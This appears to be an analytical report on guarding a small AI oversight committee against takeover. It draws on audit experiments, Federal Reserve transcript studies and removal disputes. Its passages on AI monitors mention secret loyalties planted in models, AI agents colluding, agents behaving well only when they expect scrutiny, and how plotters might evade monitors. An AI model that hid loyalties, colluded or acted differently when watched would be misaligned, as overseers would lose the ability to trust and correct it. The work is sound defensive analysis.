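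Field experiments show that imperfect monitors can reduce corruption without an endless chain of monitors above them. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. After the villages had received their grants but before they started work, Olken told a randomly chosen group that government auditors would definitely inspect their projects. The other villages had about a 4 percent chance of an audit.

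To measure theft, Olken's engineers dug samples from the finished roads, checked local prices and asked villagers about wages. They compared their estimate of each road's cost with what the village claimed to have spent. On average, about 24 percent of the money was missing. Making an audit certain reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. This is encouraging because the auditors could have taken bribes themselves, in which case more audits would only have moved money from one set of officials to another.

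But almost 20 percent of the money was still missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. The auditors mostly found procedural faults that could not prove a crime. Project officials in audited villages also gave more jobs to their relatives, so they may have replaced one kind of corruption with another.

Olken also tested monitoring by villagers, using invitations to public meetings about the projects and, in some villages, anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent, but neither measure had a clear effect on missing money overall. The comment forms did reduce it where schools handed them out, an arrangement that kept village officials from steering the forms toward their supporters. An oversight body that wants reports from its staff should be as careful in choosing who runs the reporting channel.

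Brazil has used random selection on a much larger scale. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities for audit in public draws held alongside the national lottery. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. For each audit, it sent 10 to 15 auditors for one or two weeks. The auditors were well paid and had been hired through a competitive examination. They worked in teams and inspected only the projects that the central office had drawn for them. If they found clear evidence of corruption elsewhere, they had to ask the central office for a new order. These rules closely followed Tirole's advice to send outsiders with little discretion on short visits.

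*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities facing their first audit with others that had been audited before. A lottery had chosen both groups, so the earlier audit was the main systematic difference between them. Corruption was about 8 percent lower in the municipalities with an earlier audit. Because this is a relative reduction, the effect is smaller than the eight percentage points Olken found. An earlier audit also raised the likelihood of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, by about 20 percent.

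News of the audits spread, and in places with local media, each additional audit of a neighboring municipality reduced corruption by about 7.5 percent. Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of legal consequences explains 72 percent of the overall reduction, far more than elections do. Mayors seem to have learned from the audits that the government was more likely to catch them than they had thought.

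### Why a takeover is different

Both programs dealt with officials who steal modest amounts repeatedly and remain subject to a stronger government. An audit that misses a corrupt mayor this year may catch the same mayor later. Someone who takes control of an AI oversight body may need to succeed only once, and could then dismiss the auditors and judges.

That makes a moderate reduction much less useful. If a committee faced a 1 percent chance of a takeover each year, the chance of at least one within 50 years would be about 39 percent. A monitor that cut the annual risk by 8 percent, the size of the effect in Brazil, would lower this only to about 37 percent. The Brazilian effect also came mainly from fear of prosecution, which would do little to deter a plotter who expected to control the courts.

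A village official can bribe a monitor only with money from the road budget, but a plotter can promise the monitor a high position in a new regime. The monitor has reason to doubt that promise, because nobody could enforce it once the plotter had won. Even so, the offer may be far larger than any reward an honest committee could give.

Some differences favor the committee. With only seven people to watch, the monitor could check all of their AI use instead of a sample. A plot also takes time, and evidence too weak to convict a mayor might be enough to suspend someone's access for a week. But plotters might switch to something the monitor doesn't check, as the Indonesian officials seem to have done.

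### AI systems as monitors

An AI monitor can read every log entry with equal care, day and night. It has no debts, family or career for a plotter to exploit. Its operators can examine its internal workings and delete it if it proves unreliable. They can also test it on 10,000 planted violations and measure how many it finds, without paying it for each one.

Operators can also test an AI monitor for favoritism by showing it the same suspicious request seven times, each time under a different overseer's name. An impartial monitor would flag all seven, while one with a secret loyalty to one overseer might flag six. This test wouldn't work on a human monitor, who would remember the first request and recognize the test. The AI might recognize it too, however, and Idowu and colleagues warn that AI agents can learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. The experiments on secret loyalties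 showed that auditors can easily miss a disposition that appears only in narrow circumstances.

The greatest weakness of AI monitors is that copies of one model fail together. If each of three monitors has an independent 10 percent chance of missing a plot, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 percent. If the three are copies of one model reading the same logs, that chance could be close to 10 percent, and even a thousand copies would then provide little more protection than one. A secret loyalty in the model would be worse, because every copy would serve the same person.

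Idowu and colleagues sort the methods people use against collusion into five groups and propose equivalents for AI systems. They study collusion among AI agents, for example when pricing programs learn to keep prices high, but a committee could apply most of these methods to its monitors.

| Method | Among people | Among AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, prison, bans from bidding | Penalties in training, loss of tools, removal |
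| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first to confess, rewards for informers | Protection for the first agent to report, agents built to detect collusion |
| Monitoring and auditing | Audits, statistical screening of bids | Logs of all messages and actions, random audits |
| Market design | Sealed bids, help for new competitors | Limits on communication, models from different developers |
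| Governance | Independent observers, staff rotation | Separate teams for building and oversight, rotation of models, human-operated shutdown |

Sanctions such as a lifelong criminal record work poorly for AI models, because a developer can change a model slightly and release it under a new name with the same flaw. Whistleblowing by AI agents is also difficult, because their reports may rest on internal calculations that nobody can check, and agents might learn to file false reports to collect rewards. In both cases, a committee would do better to rely on evidence that people can examine, such as log entries.

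Diversity among monitors is the most useful item on the list for a committee worried about shared flaws. Idowu and colleagues cite research in which groups of language models colluded less when the groups were larger and used more varied algorithms. Three monitors from three developers would be unlikely to share a deliberately planted loyalty, but they could share blind spots if the developers had trained them on similar data. They would also agree for innocent reasons, which makes it hard to tell collusion from ordinary similarity. If a company's chief executive sat on the committee, that company's model should not review the chief executive's logs.

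Using an AI monitor means trusting whoever can retrain it or change its instructions. Companies have a similar problem with internal auditors, who check how well managers control risks. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains that these auditors report directly to the board so that they don't depend on the managers they assess, but acknowledges that senior managers can still capture them. On the seven-member committee, the board members are themselves under surveillance, so control of the AI monitor would have to lie outside the committee, with changes needing approval from more than one body. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that monitors for detecting AI that has escaped human control should be independent of the leading AI developers and have lasting funding from outside the industry.

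People would still have to read the AI monitor's reports, but Bollinger and colleagues found that as AI agents prove useful, their operators check the output less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. After a year of accurate reports, a human reviewer might approve the AI's findings without opening the logs. Rahman's method can help here too. The outside organizer could slip deliberate mistakes into 5 percent of the AI's reports, such as clearing a suspicious request or accusing a fictitious overseer, and reward the reviewer for finding them.

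## How being watched changes a committee's decisions

Even an honest and attentive monitor can make a committee's decisions worse. Overseers who know that someone is watching may prepare more carefully, but they may also avoid any vote that could look foolish or disloyal. That is a serious problem for a body that exists partly to stop dangerous projects, because it needs members who will say that a popular project is a mistake.

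### Seeing results and seeing actions

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that the effect of watching an expert depends on what the employer sees. Seeing the results of the expert's actions improves the expert's incentives, but seeing the actions themselves can push the expert to do what looks competent, even when the expert privately has good reason to do something else.

Prat's main example is easy to apply to AI. Suppose an overseer who wants to look skilled must recommend whether a project should continue. Half of all models are safe and half of all overseers are skilled, but nobody, including the overseer, knows whether this overseer is skilled. Skilled overseers always recognize a safe model, but if the model is dangerous, they can only guess. Unskilled overseers guess in both cases.

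Suppose the public sees the recommendation, later learns whether the model was safe, and assumes that overseers say what they believe. The public will then estimate the chance that this overseer is skilled as follows.

| Recommendation | Model proves safe | Model proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 67% | 50% |
| Halt | 0% | 50% |

An overseer who privately doubts the project can only lose by recommending a halt, so they recommend continuing. All the other overseers do the same, and the recommendation is right only half the time. If the public saw only whether the overseer had been right, and not the recommendation itself, giving an honest opinion would be the best way to look skilled, and the recommendation would be right five times in eight.

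The example depends on skilled overseers being much better at recognizing safe models than dangerous ones. If they could also recognize a dangerous model at least 75 percent of the time, doubters would speak up even in public, and openness would also help by revealing who was skilled. Better tests for dangerous models would therefore make it safer to publish overseers' recommendations. Strong public opinion makes this riskier. *Costly transparency* (2012), a later refinement of this theory, concludes that when people already lean heavily toward one answer, an employer who benefits from seeing the results does better to see only the results.

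Prat gives suggestive evidence from finance. Professional investors monitor American pension funds closely and discuss strategy with the managers, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. One study found that the pension funds did worse. But the two kinds of fund differ in other ways, and a committee is a better test.

### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets American interest rates. Its 19 members are the seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Federal Reserve banks. From the 1970s, staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff erased the tapes afterwards. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan disclosed that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay, and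 later decided to do the same for future meetings.

Most members had spoken for years without expecting publication, and then suddenly had to assume that outsiders would one day read every word. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements."

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the surprise to study 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. Members rarely dissented in formal votes, so the researchers looked for disagreement with Greenspan's proposals during the discussion. Members disagreed less often after 1993. But comparing the years before and after can't separate the effect of publication from other changes. The economy was different, President Bill Clinton was appointing governors with more academic backgrounds, and Fed staff had begun to edit the transcripts lightly.

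*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) reduced this problem by comparing members with one another. Newcomers have more to prove than veterans, so publication should affect them more, whereas a change in the economy affects everyone. The study followed the 19 members who were serving at the time of the disclosure, for up to four years on each side of it, and used software to sort their remarks by topic. It also separated the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare, from the discussion of policy, in which they react to the chairman's proposal.

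After 1993, the average member spoke about 30 percent more words in the policy discussion but made 16 percent fewer separate statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions. Members were reading out longer prepared remarks and responding to each other less. Ellen Meade, who later advised the Fed's governors, described the same change in a 2026 interview with Hays, *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*. She was not sure that members had stopped debating, since people can also debate through prepared statements.

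Newcomers changed the most. In the discussion of the economy, they cited more numbers and raised a wider range of topics, which suggests they had prepared more. In the policy discussion, they asked fewer questions, raised a narrower range of topics and became more likely to agree with Greenspan. Their agreement rose only about 3.5 percent relative to colleagues with 20 more years of experience. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent, they found no statistically significant difference between newcomers and veterans. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because comparing the two groups would not reveal a fall in dissent that both shared.

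Hansen and colleagues judged that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. Their main reason was that newcomers became more influential after 1993, in that the topics they raised better predicted what their colleagues, and Greenspan in particular, discussed later. This is only indirect evidence of better decisions, because a newcomer who was good at guessing what the chairman wanted to discuss would also appear influential.

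*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) estimates how often members were right, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Before the change, governors disagreed with the chairman 29 percent of the time. That rate then fell by about ten percentage points, while the rate for regional presidents fell by about four. Yet the estimated chance of a correct recommendation rose overall. The paper's main explanation is that members who habitually preferred high or low interest rates suppressed that preference to look competent and unbiased.

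That result is encouraging, but it relies on a statistical model of what the right policy was, since nobody can observe this directly. Openness also improved recommendations only in recessions, and made them worse in booms. It was better overall if mistakes in recessions and booms are equally bad, but might not be if mistakes in booms are much worse. An AI oversight body should worry much more about missing a danger than about ordering an unnecessary halt, because a halt wastes time and money while a missed danger could be irreversible. We can't tell from the Fed evidence which of these mistakes openness would make more common.

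Publication also made the regional presidents more responsive to unemployment in their own districts. Overseers who represent a country or a company might similarly start tailoring what they say to the audience at home.

### Moving the argument out of the room

Members can keep their disagreements off the recording by settling them before the meeting. Calomiris (2020) argues that the Fed's members do this with disagreements that might embarrass them. Governors cast about 55 percent of the dissenting votes between 1957 and 1993, but only 4 of the 76 between 1994 and 2013. The governors work in the same buildings as the chairman, while the regional presidents are spread across the country. Laurence Meyer, a governor in the late 1990s, recalled that the chairman used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning.

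Publication may not be the cause, even though the timing fits. Greenspan may have been growing more dominant anyway, and dissent has varied widely since then under the same rule. Lacker (2024) counts 0.70 formal dissents per meeting under Janet Yellen and 0.31 under Jerome Powell. Private talks with the chairman don't explain the newcomers' behavior, because Hansen and colleagues' main results became stronger when they left out the other governors.

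Even so, the possibility should worry anyone who wants to record an AI oversight body's meetings. If the seven members responded by arguing privately in pairs, the transcript would contain little. Plotters would also be harder to find, because honest members would be talking privately too, and a secret meeting between two plotters would no longer stand out.

### Voting to halt a project

A small loss of candor can have a large effect on a committee's vote. Suppose a model is dangerous, four of the seven members must vote to halt it, and each member independently has a 60 percent chance of recognizing the danger. If they all vote as they believe, the committee halts the model about 71 percent of the time. If one in four of the members who recognize the danger keeps quiet and votes to continue, this falls to about 39 percent.

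Members of the FOMC worried mainly about looking incompetent, but an AI overseer under surveillance might also worry about looking disloyal. An overseer who repeatedly votes to halt a project could be cautious or could be trying to help a rival company catch up, and observers couldn't tell which from the votes alone.

A monitor that treats dissent as a warning sign can discourage loyal members from dissenting, which makes the remaining dissent look more suspicious. Suppose that 2 percent of overseers are plotting, and that 30 percent of plotters and 20 percent of loyal members vote against the majority on some question. A dissenter then has about a 3 percent chance of being a plotter, so the vote is nearly worthless as evidence. But if fear of suspicion cuts dissent among loyal members to 2 percent while plotters dissent as often as before, a dissenter's chance of being a plotter rises to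 about 23 percent. Plotters are no more common than before, but the remaining loyal dissenters have even more reason to give up. A clever plotter would avoid suspicion by voting with the majority.

Whether a halt was justified is also hard to learn afterward. If a project continues, people may eventually find out whether the model was safe, but if the committee stops it, they see the delay and expense immediately and may never learn whether the danger was real. In Prat's model, this makes experts more likely to conform, because only the fear of failure deters them from conforming, and that fear weakens when results are harder to observe. An oversight body could partly fix this by paying outside experts to keep testing a halted model in isolation and publish what they find.

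### Delaying release

The Fed still publishes its transcripts after about five years, and the Bank of England waits seven or eight. Meade told Hays that the delay should be long enough that members don't worry about readers while they speak. But Koroes (2026), in *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*, reports that Hetzel, a former Richmond Fed official, wants the Fed to publish transcripts sooner so that it is more accountable.

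Delaying disclosure doesn't remove the effect on debate, since all the changes after 1993 happened under the five-year rule. It also does little to stop a plot if the monitor has to wait five years too, because the plotters may have succeeded long before it reads anything. But if an AI monitor can transcribe and search each meeting immediately, members will speak as cautiously as if there were no delay.

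A better rule might be to seal the recording and let independent parties open it early only if they find other evidence of a plot. The committee itself should not hold the key. Prat points out that an employer who has promised not to look at the record will be most tempted to break the promise when it did the most good, because that is when the record reveals the most about the expert.

Prat's argument also supports releasing records after a particular event instead of after a fixed number of years. Sweden, for example, gives citizens no right to information about a government decision until officials have carried it out. An AI oversight body could publish its debate about a halted model once outside tests were finished, when readers could judge the members by whether they had been right.

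### Recording votes but not debate

Members might speak more freely if the monitor recorded only their votes. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes model a committee whose members want to look competent. If outsiders see only the votes, members pool what they know and vote for whatever the combined evidence supports. If outsiders also see the discussion, members stick to their first opinions even after colleagues have convinced them otherwise, because changing their minds would make them look less competent. On an AI oversight committee, a member who switched sides might also appear to have been bribed.

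But votes leave out most of the disagreement. According to Iaryczower and colleagues, 22 percent of the recommendations that FOMC members voiced between 1970 and 2008 differed from the final decision, compared with 7 percent of formal votes. In June 2026 the FOMC voted unanimously to leave interest rates unchanged, although Fortune (2026) reported that a handful of participants had seen a case for raising them immediately. Members do sometimes dissent by name, and *Interrogating confusion at the Fed* (Sahm, 2026) describes how two of them voted for an increase that October. On an AI committee, however, publishing names with votes would let anyone who had threatened a member with damaging private information check whether the member had obeyed.

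The Bank of England has adopted a compromise that Kevin Warsh, now the Fed's chairman, recommended in 2014. It no longer records the first day of its meetings, when members review the economy, though the minutes still summarize what they said. It records the second day, when they argue for a decision, and publishes the transcript later. In May 2026 the Miami Herald quoted Warsh as saying that the tape recorder "still looms large" at the Fed.

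An AI oversight body could discuss a model's risks in an unrecorded session and then record each member's vote with a short written reason. The reasons would make it easier to tell a consistent worry about safety from a habit of voting against one company. Members could still plot in the unrecorded session, but they could do that elsewhere anyway.

### Monitoring AI use but not speech

Logs of AI use are better than transcripts or voting records for catching a plotter who relies on AI, and they leave members free to argue in private.

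Overseers may use AI to think as well as to act. A member who doubts a popular project might ask the AI for the strongest case against it before raising the doubt with anyone. If six colleagues could read that exchange the next morning, as they could on the fictional committee in *AI 2027*, the log might discourage members from exploring half-formed doubts, as a tape recorder would.

The committee could reduce this problem by treating instructions to the AI differently from questions. Every member could immediately see any instruction that changed a model, granted someone access or assigned computing power. Questions would go into a sealed log, which a program would search only for breaches of specific rules. Those rules would have to cover requests for advice on taking control, because a plotter may need a strategy long before giving the AI an instruction.

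## Who may remove an overseer, and on what evidence

Suppose an automated search of the logs indicates that one of the seven members trained a model without approval, and the member calls it a misunderstanding. Somebody has to decide whether to believe the member, and the decision will settle the matter only if it is legitimate, meaning that the people subject to it have reason to accept the authority of whoever made it.

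A decision can be legal without being legitimate. The committee could follow its charter exactly and still expel a member on evidence nobody else has seen, and the member's supporters would have little reason to accept the result. A legitimate decision can be unpopular, but a member who resents losing a fair hearing can still recognize that they would have wanted the same procedure for any other suspect.

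### Judges who gain from the verdict

If the committee removes its own members, those who remain gain influence each time they expel someone. Decisions take four votes, and each of the seven members belongs to 20 of the 35 possible groups of four, or 57 percent. If one member leaves and decisions still take four votes, each of the other six belongs to 10 of 15 such groups, or 67 percent. They gain this influence whether or not the person they expelled was guilty, so the government or company that nominated that person has grounds to doubt even a correct verdict. But colleagues also know the work, can read the logs and can act the same day.

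The US House of Representatives reduces this conflict of interest by letting voters fill the empty seat. In December 2023, the House expelled George Santos, a New York Republican, by the required two-thirds vote. More than 100 Republicans voted to expel him although their party had only a slim majority, and a Democrat won the special election for his seat. Published evidence also seems to have mattered. A motion to expel Santos had failed 179–213 a month earlier, before the House Ethics Committee released its findings. The December motion passed 311–114.

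### Watchdogs dismissed by the president they watched

Inspectors general look for fraud and misconduct in US government agencies. President Trump fired 17 of them in January 2025. According to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*, he cited only unspecified "changing priorities," and eight of them sued because Congress had not received the required 30 days' notice. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Congress passed the law requiring notice and a reason in 2022, after Trump fired other inspectors general in 2020.

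In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law (GovExec, *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides*, 2025), but she refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general because they had not shown irreparable harm. Trump could have dismissed them again after giving proper notice, and she wrote that being unable to work for 30 days "is not irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). She left open whether they could receive back pay. No later ruling appears to have reinstated any of them.

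Reyes was weighing the harm to the officials. If a member of the seven-member committee dismissed the monitor unlawfully, the committee might lose far more in those 30 days than the monitor did, because that member could use the time to retrain the AI. A notice rule would protect the committee better if a dismissal took effect only after the notice period and the monitor kept full access to the logs until then.

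The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews whether the executive branch's counterterrorism work adequately protects Americans' privacy and freedoms. Trump dismissed its three Democratic members in January 2025. Midpage's summary of the resulting case, *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025), notes that this left one Republican, too few for the quorum the board needs to act. Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported in May that Judge Reggie Walton had declared their dismissals void. Walton reasoned that if a president could remove members at will, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee," as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

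The government appealed, and the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended Walton's order in July. In October the court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The appeal was evidently still undecided in mid-November 2026, when James (2026) published *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. By then it was too late to reinstate Felten, whose term had expired and who could have stayed on only until January 2026. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028.

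Removing three members was enough to stop the board from working, so nobody had to corrupt its members or win their votes. For the removed members, a slow appeal then had much the same effect as losing.

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the exception for the Federal Reserve

The privacy board's members had to wait for a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress had allowed presidents to remove the FTC's five commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." In March 2025 Trump dismissed the last two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction was unconstitutional. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's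 Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the restriction.

The majority's argument is partly about legitimacy. Officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters, and an official the president can't dismiss breaks that chain. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the ruling gives presidents "a license to act in defiance of those very laws" they must carry out, as quoted in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. Accountability through the president works badly when the danger is a president who wants to use AI to stay in power, because such a president could dismiss everyone in a position to notice long before the voters had another chance to object.

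The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but similar rules at dozens of other agencies now look vulnerable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The next day, the Court declined to hear an appeal from a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*). Lower courts are still working out how far the ruling reaches. *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) describes appeals judges considering removals at two little-known boards that November.

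In the Court's view, an agency uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases internally or sues in federal court. An American commission that could block a dangerous AI model would probably do at least one of these things, so the president could probably dismiss its members at will. A panel that only investigated and reported would have a better claim to protection, so American law may protect overseers less the more power they have over AI. Even such a panel's protection is uncertain, as the privacy board's case shows.

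Congress could still try to protect such a commission through its voting rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority, since a supermajority on a commission balanced between the parties would need at least one vote from the minority party. But a president could dismiss the minority party's members, as Trump did at the FTC, and leave their seats empty.

The effect of paralyzing a commission depends on what the law allows when it can't act. If developers need its approval before they release a model, as under the proposed MONITOR Act, paralysis stops every release, but if they may release models unless it objects, every model gets through. A president who wanted to help a favored company would therefore have good reason to disable a commission that must object to stop a release, but would have to take control of one whose approval is required.

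On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in favor of Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. Her case is closer to that of an accused overseer, because Trump said he was removing her for cause after the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency accused her of committing mortgage fraud before she took office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the Court upheld the governors' protection because of the central bank's distinct history. An AI commission would struggle to claim a similar history.

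The procedure the Court described would be easier to copy. A governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them with arguments and evidence, perhaps only in writing. Whether there is cause for removal depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how it relates to the governor's duties. Judges can review the president's decision and let a governor who is likely to win stay in office during the case. Cook therefore kept her job, but the Court did not decide whether the accusation was true or whether Trump could eventually remove her.

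Letting accused officials stay in office protects loyal ones from false accusations, but it would be dangerous to let an accused member of the seven-member committee keep full use of the AI. A court could suspend the accused overseer's access to the AI while letting them keep their seat and vote.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The best-known removal at an AI company lasted five days. On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed him from the board. The four were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three directors who did not work for the company. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. The dispute concerned honesty and management, and the directors did not accuse Altman of plotting to take control of AI.

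The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Altman returned as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The employees' revolt doesn't prove that the directors were wrong, because many employees expected to sell shares soon at a high price and the crisis put that sale at risk. But the directors gave them no specific evidence to weigh against their own interests. An outside law firm later reviewed the episode, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and Altman rejoined the board.

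In October 2025 Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the evidence came from another executive, Mira Murati, and Sutskever had not checked all of it with the people involved. He had thought about Altman's removal for at least a year, but waited until most of the directors were no longer clearly friendly to Altman. He did not show Altman the memo because he expected Altman to make the problem disappear.

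Sutskever's reason for secrecy would apply in many cases where a chief executive really was plotting, because the accused can pressure witnesses, delete records or replace directors. But secrecy also kept Altman from correcting any mistakes in the memo, and the directors had not tested their case when people demanded to see it. They could have suspended Altman first, preserved the records and asked an outside investigator to hear both sides within a few weeks. Employees might still have revolted, but they would have been opposing an inquiry instead of an unexplained dismissal.

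### Removing directors and trustees in 2026

Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the company's directors and can replace them at any time. This gives a formally separate body the power to remove a director who misuses the company's AI. But Fortune (2026) reported in June that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, and that Altman selected the current board. If most of the company's directors joined a conspiracy, the power to remove them would rest largely with the conspirators.

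A nonprofit has no shareholders who could vote out its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the Foundation and could go to court, but that would probably be slow. Fortune quotes one critic, Fried, who expects nothing drastic from the directors soon but thinks they are hardly more constrained than they were in 2023. He argues that a structure meant to last for decades has to work even if the current directors' successors are less agreeable.

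Anthropic separates the two roles more clearly. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing to sell shares to the public, states that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic intends the trustees to be financially disinterested. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, holds 50.1 percent of the votes on the remaining directors. The founders can therefore choose a minority of the board alone, but they need the Trust's cooperation to choose the rest.

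The Trust has a majority only when all its seats are filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, describes the board shortly before the share sale. The Trust held four of the seven seats, but one of its four was empty. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. If the board had split along those lines, the vacancy would have given the shareholders' side control without anyone removing a director.

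The trustees themselves are harder to hold to account. According to Anthropic, existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and loops notes that trustees serve one-year terms. They could therefore drop a troublesome colleague without proving anything, by waiting a few months and electing someone else. If five trustees decided by simple majority, three could replace the other two within a year. Short terms limit how long a corrupt trustee can stay, but they also make an honest one dependent on the others. Madison wanted to avoid this kind of dependence when he defended permanent posts for judges.

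Shareholders may also be able to change the arrangement. When loops wrote, the agreement governing the Trust was not public, and loops inferred that it must contain any procedure for dissolving the Trust. After the filing, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Trust's power has no end date but that amendments could change it. The filing also creates shares that let employees vote on a few matters. OpenAI's employees had no such vote in 2023, but their threat to leave was more effective than most votes would have been.

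### Comparing the rules

A removal procedure can fail in the same two ways as a monitor. It can expel a loyal overseer or leave a plotter in place, and a rule that makes one error less likely usually makes the other more likely.

| Rule | Error it makes less likely | Error it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow overseers decide | Leaving a plotter in place while outsiders study the case | Expelling a loyal rival, or sparing a guilty friend |
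| The appointer decides | Keeping a plotter whom colleagues protect | Expelling a loyal member who defies the appointer |
| A court decides | Expelling a loyal member on weak evidence | Leaving a plotter in place during a long case |
| Voters decide | Keeping a plotter whom other officials protect | Expelling a loyal but unpopular member, or missing a plot that only secret records reveal |
| Suspension comes before expulsion | Leaving a plotter with access during an inquiry, or expelling a loyal member in haste | Locking out loyal members for short periods |
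| The accused sees the evidence | Expelling a loyal member because of a mistake or forgery | Losing a plotter who learns what the monitor can detect |
| A supermajority decides, without the accused | Expelling a loyal member | Keeping a plotter who has a few allies |
| Whoever chose the member fills the seat | Expelling a loyal member in order to take the seat | Replacing a plotter with another from the same corrupt source |
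| The accused can appeal | Letting a wrongful expulsion stand | Restoring a plotter, or delaying the removal |
| Surveillance powers expire | Using old powers to accuse loyal members | Missing a plot that begins after the powers lapse |

On a small committee, a supermajority rule makes a difference only if its threshold is high. Without the accused, six members vote, and a two-thirds rule would require four votes, the same as a simple majority.

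Suppose each of the six has an independent 30 percent chance of believing a false accusation and an 80 percent chance of believing a true one. If removal takes four votes, they will expel a loyal member about 7 percent of the time and a plotter about 90 percent of the time. If it takes five, the figures fall to about 1 percent and 66 percent. The higher threshold nearly eliminates wrongful expulsions, but it makes an ally much more valuable to a plotter. If one of the six always votes no, the chance of expelling the plotter falls from about 90 to 74 percent when removal takes four votes, and from about 66 to 33 percent when it takes five.

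Suspension makes it easier to set a high threshold for expulsion, because the committee can cut off access quickly and take longer to decide whether to expel. Suppose that leaving a plotter with access during an inquiry is 20 times as harmful as locking out a loyal member for the same period. The committee should then suspend access whenever the chance of guilt is above about 5 percent, even if it wants to be 90 percent sure before it expels anyone. A failed lie-detector test that left a 20 percent chance of guilt would justify suspension but fall far short of the threshold for expulsion.

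Such a low threshold would lock out many loyal members, which is tolerable only if suspension does them little harm. In particular, suspended members should keep their votes. If they lost them and a majority of the remaining members could act, a chair with two allies could control the committee by three votes to two after suspending only two opponents. Letting a plotter vote is much less dangerous than letting them use the AI in private. A suspension should also lapse after a few weeks unless an outside body renews it, since otherwise the committee could expel people without ever proving a case.

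Investigators can disclose the evidence without publishing all of it. The accused could see the log entries behind the charge while the monitor's search methods stayed secret, a lawyer with security clearance could examine any material that would help someone build a weapon, and the public could read a summary. A plotter could still learn something about the monitor from these disclosures, so investigators should copy the records and suspend the accused's access before they show their evidence.

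If the company that nominated an expelled member also chooses the replacement, its rivals have less to gain from a false accusation. But if that company was part of a plot to capture the oversight body, it could nominate another plotter. A court or another outside body could be allowed to veto nominees linked to the plot, but not to choose the replacement.

Expiry dates on surveillance powers can also help plotters on the committee. If renewal needs five of the seven members' votes, three plotters can end the surveillance by voting no. If the surveillance instead continues until the members repeal it, a monitor with embarrassing files may be able to frighten them out of repealing it, as members of Congress feared with Hoover. A legislature outside the committee could decide instead, and logs made before the powers lapsed could be kept under seal so that plotters would not gain by waiting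 for the deadline.

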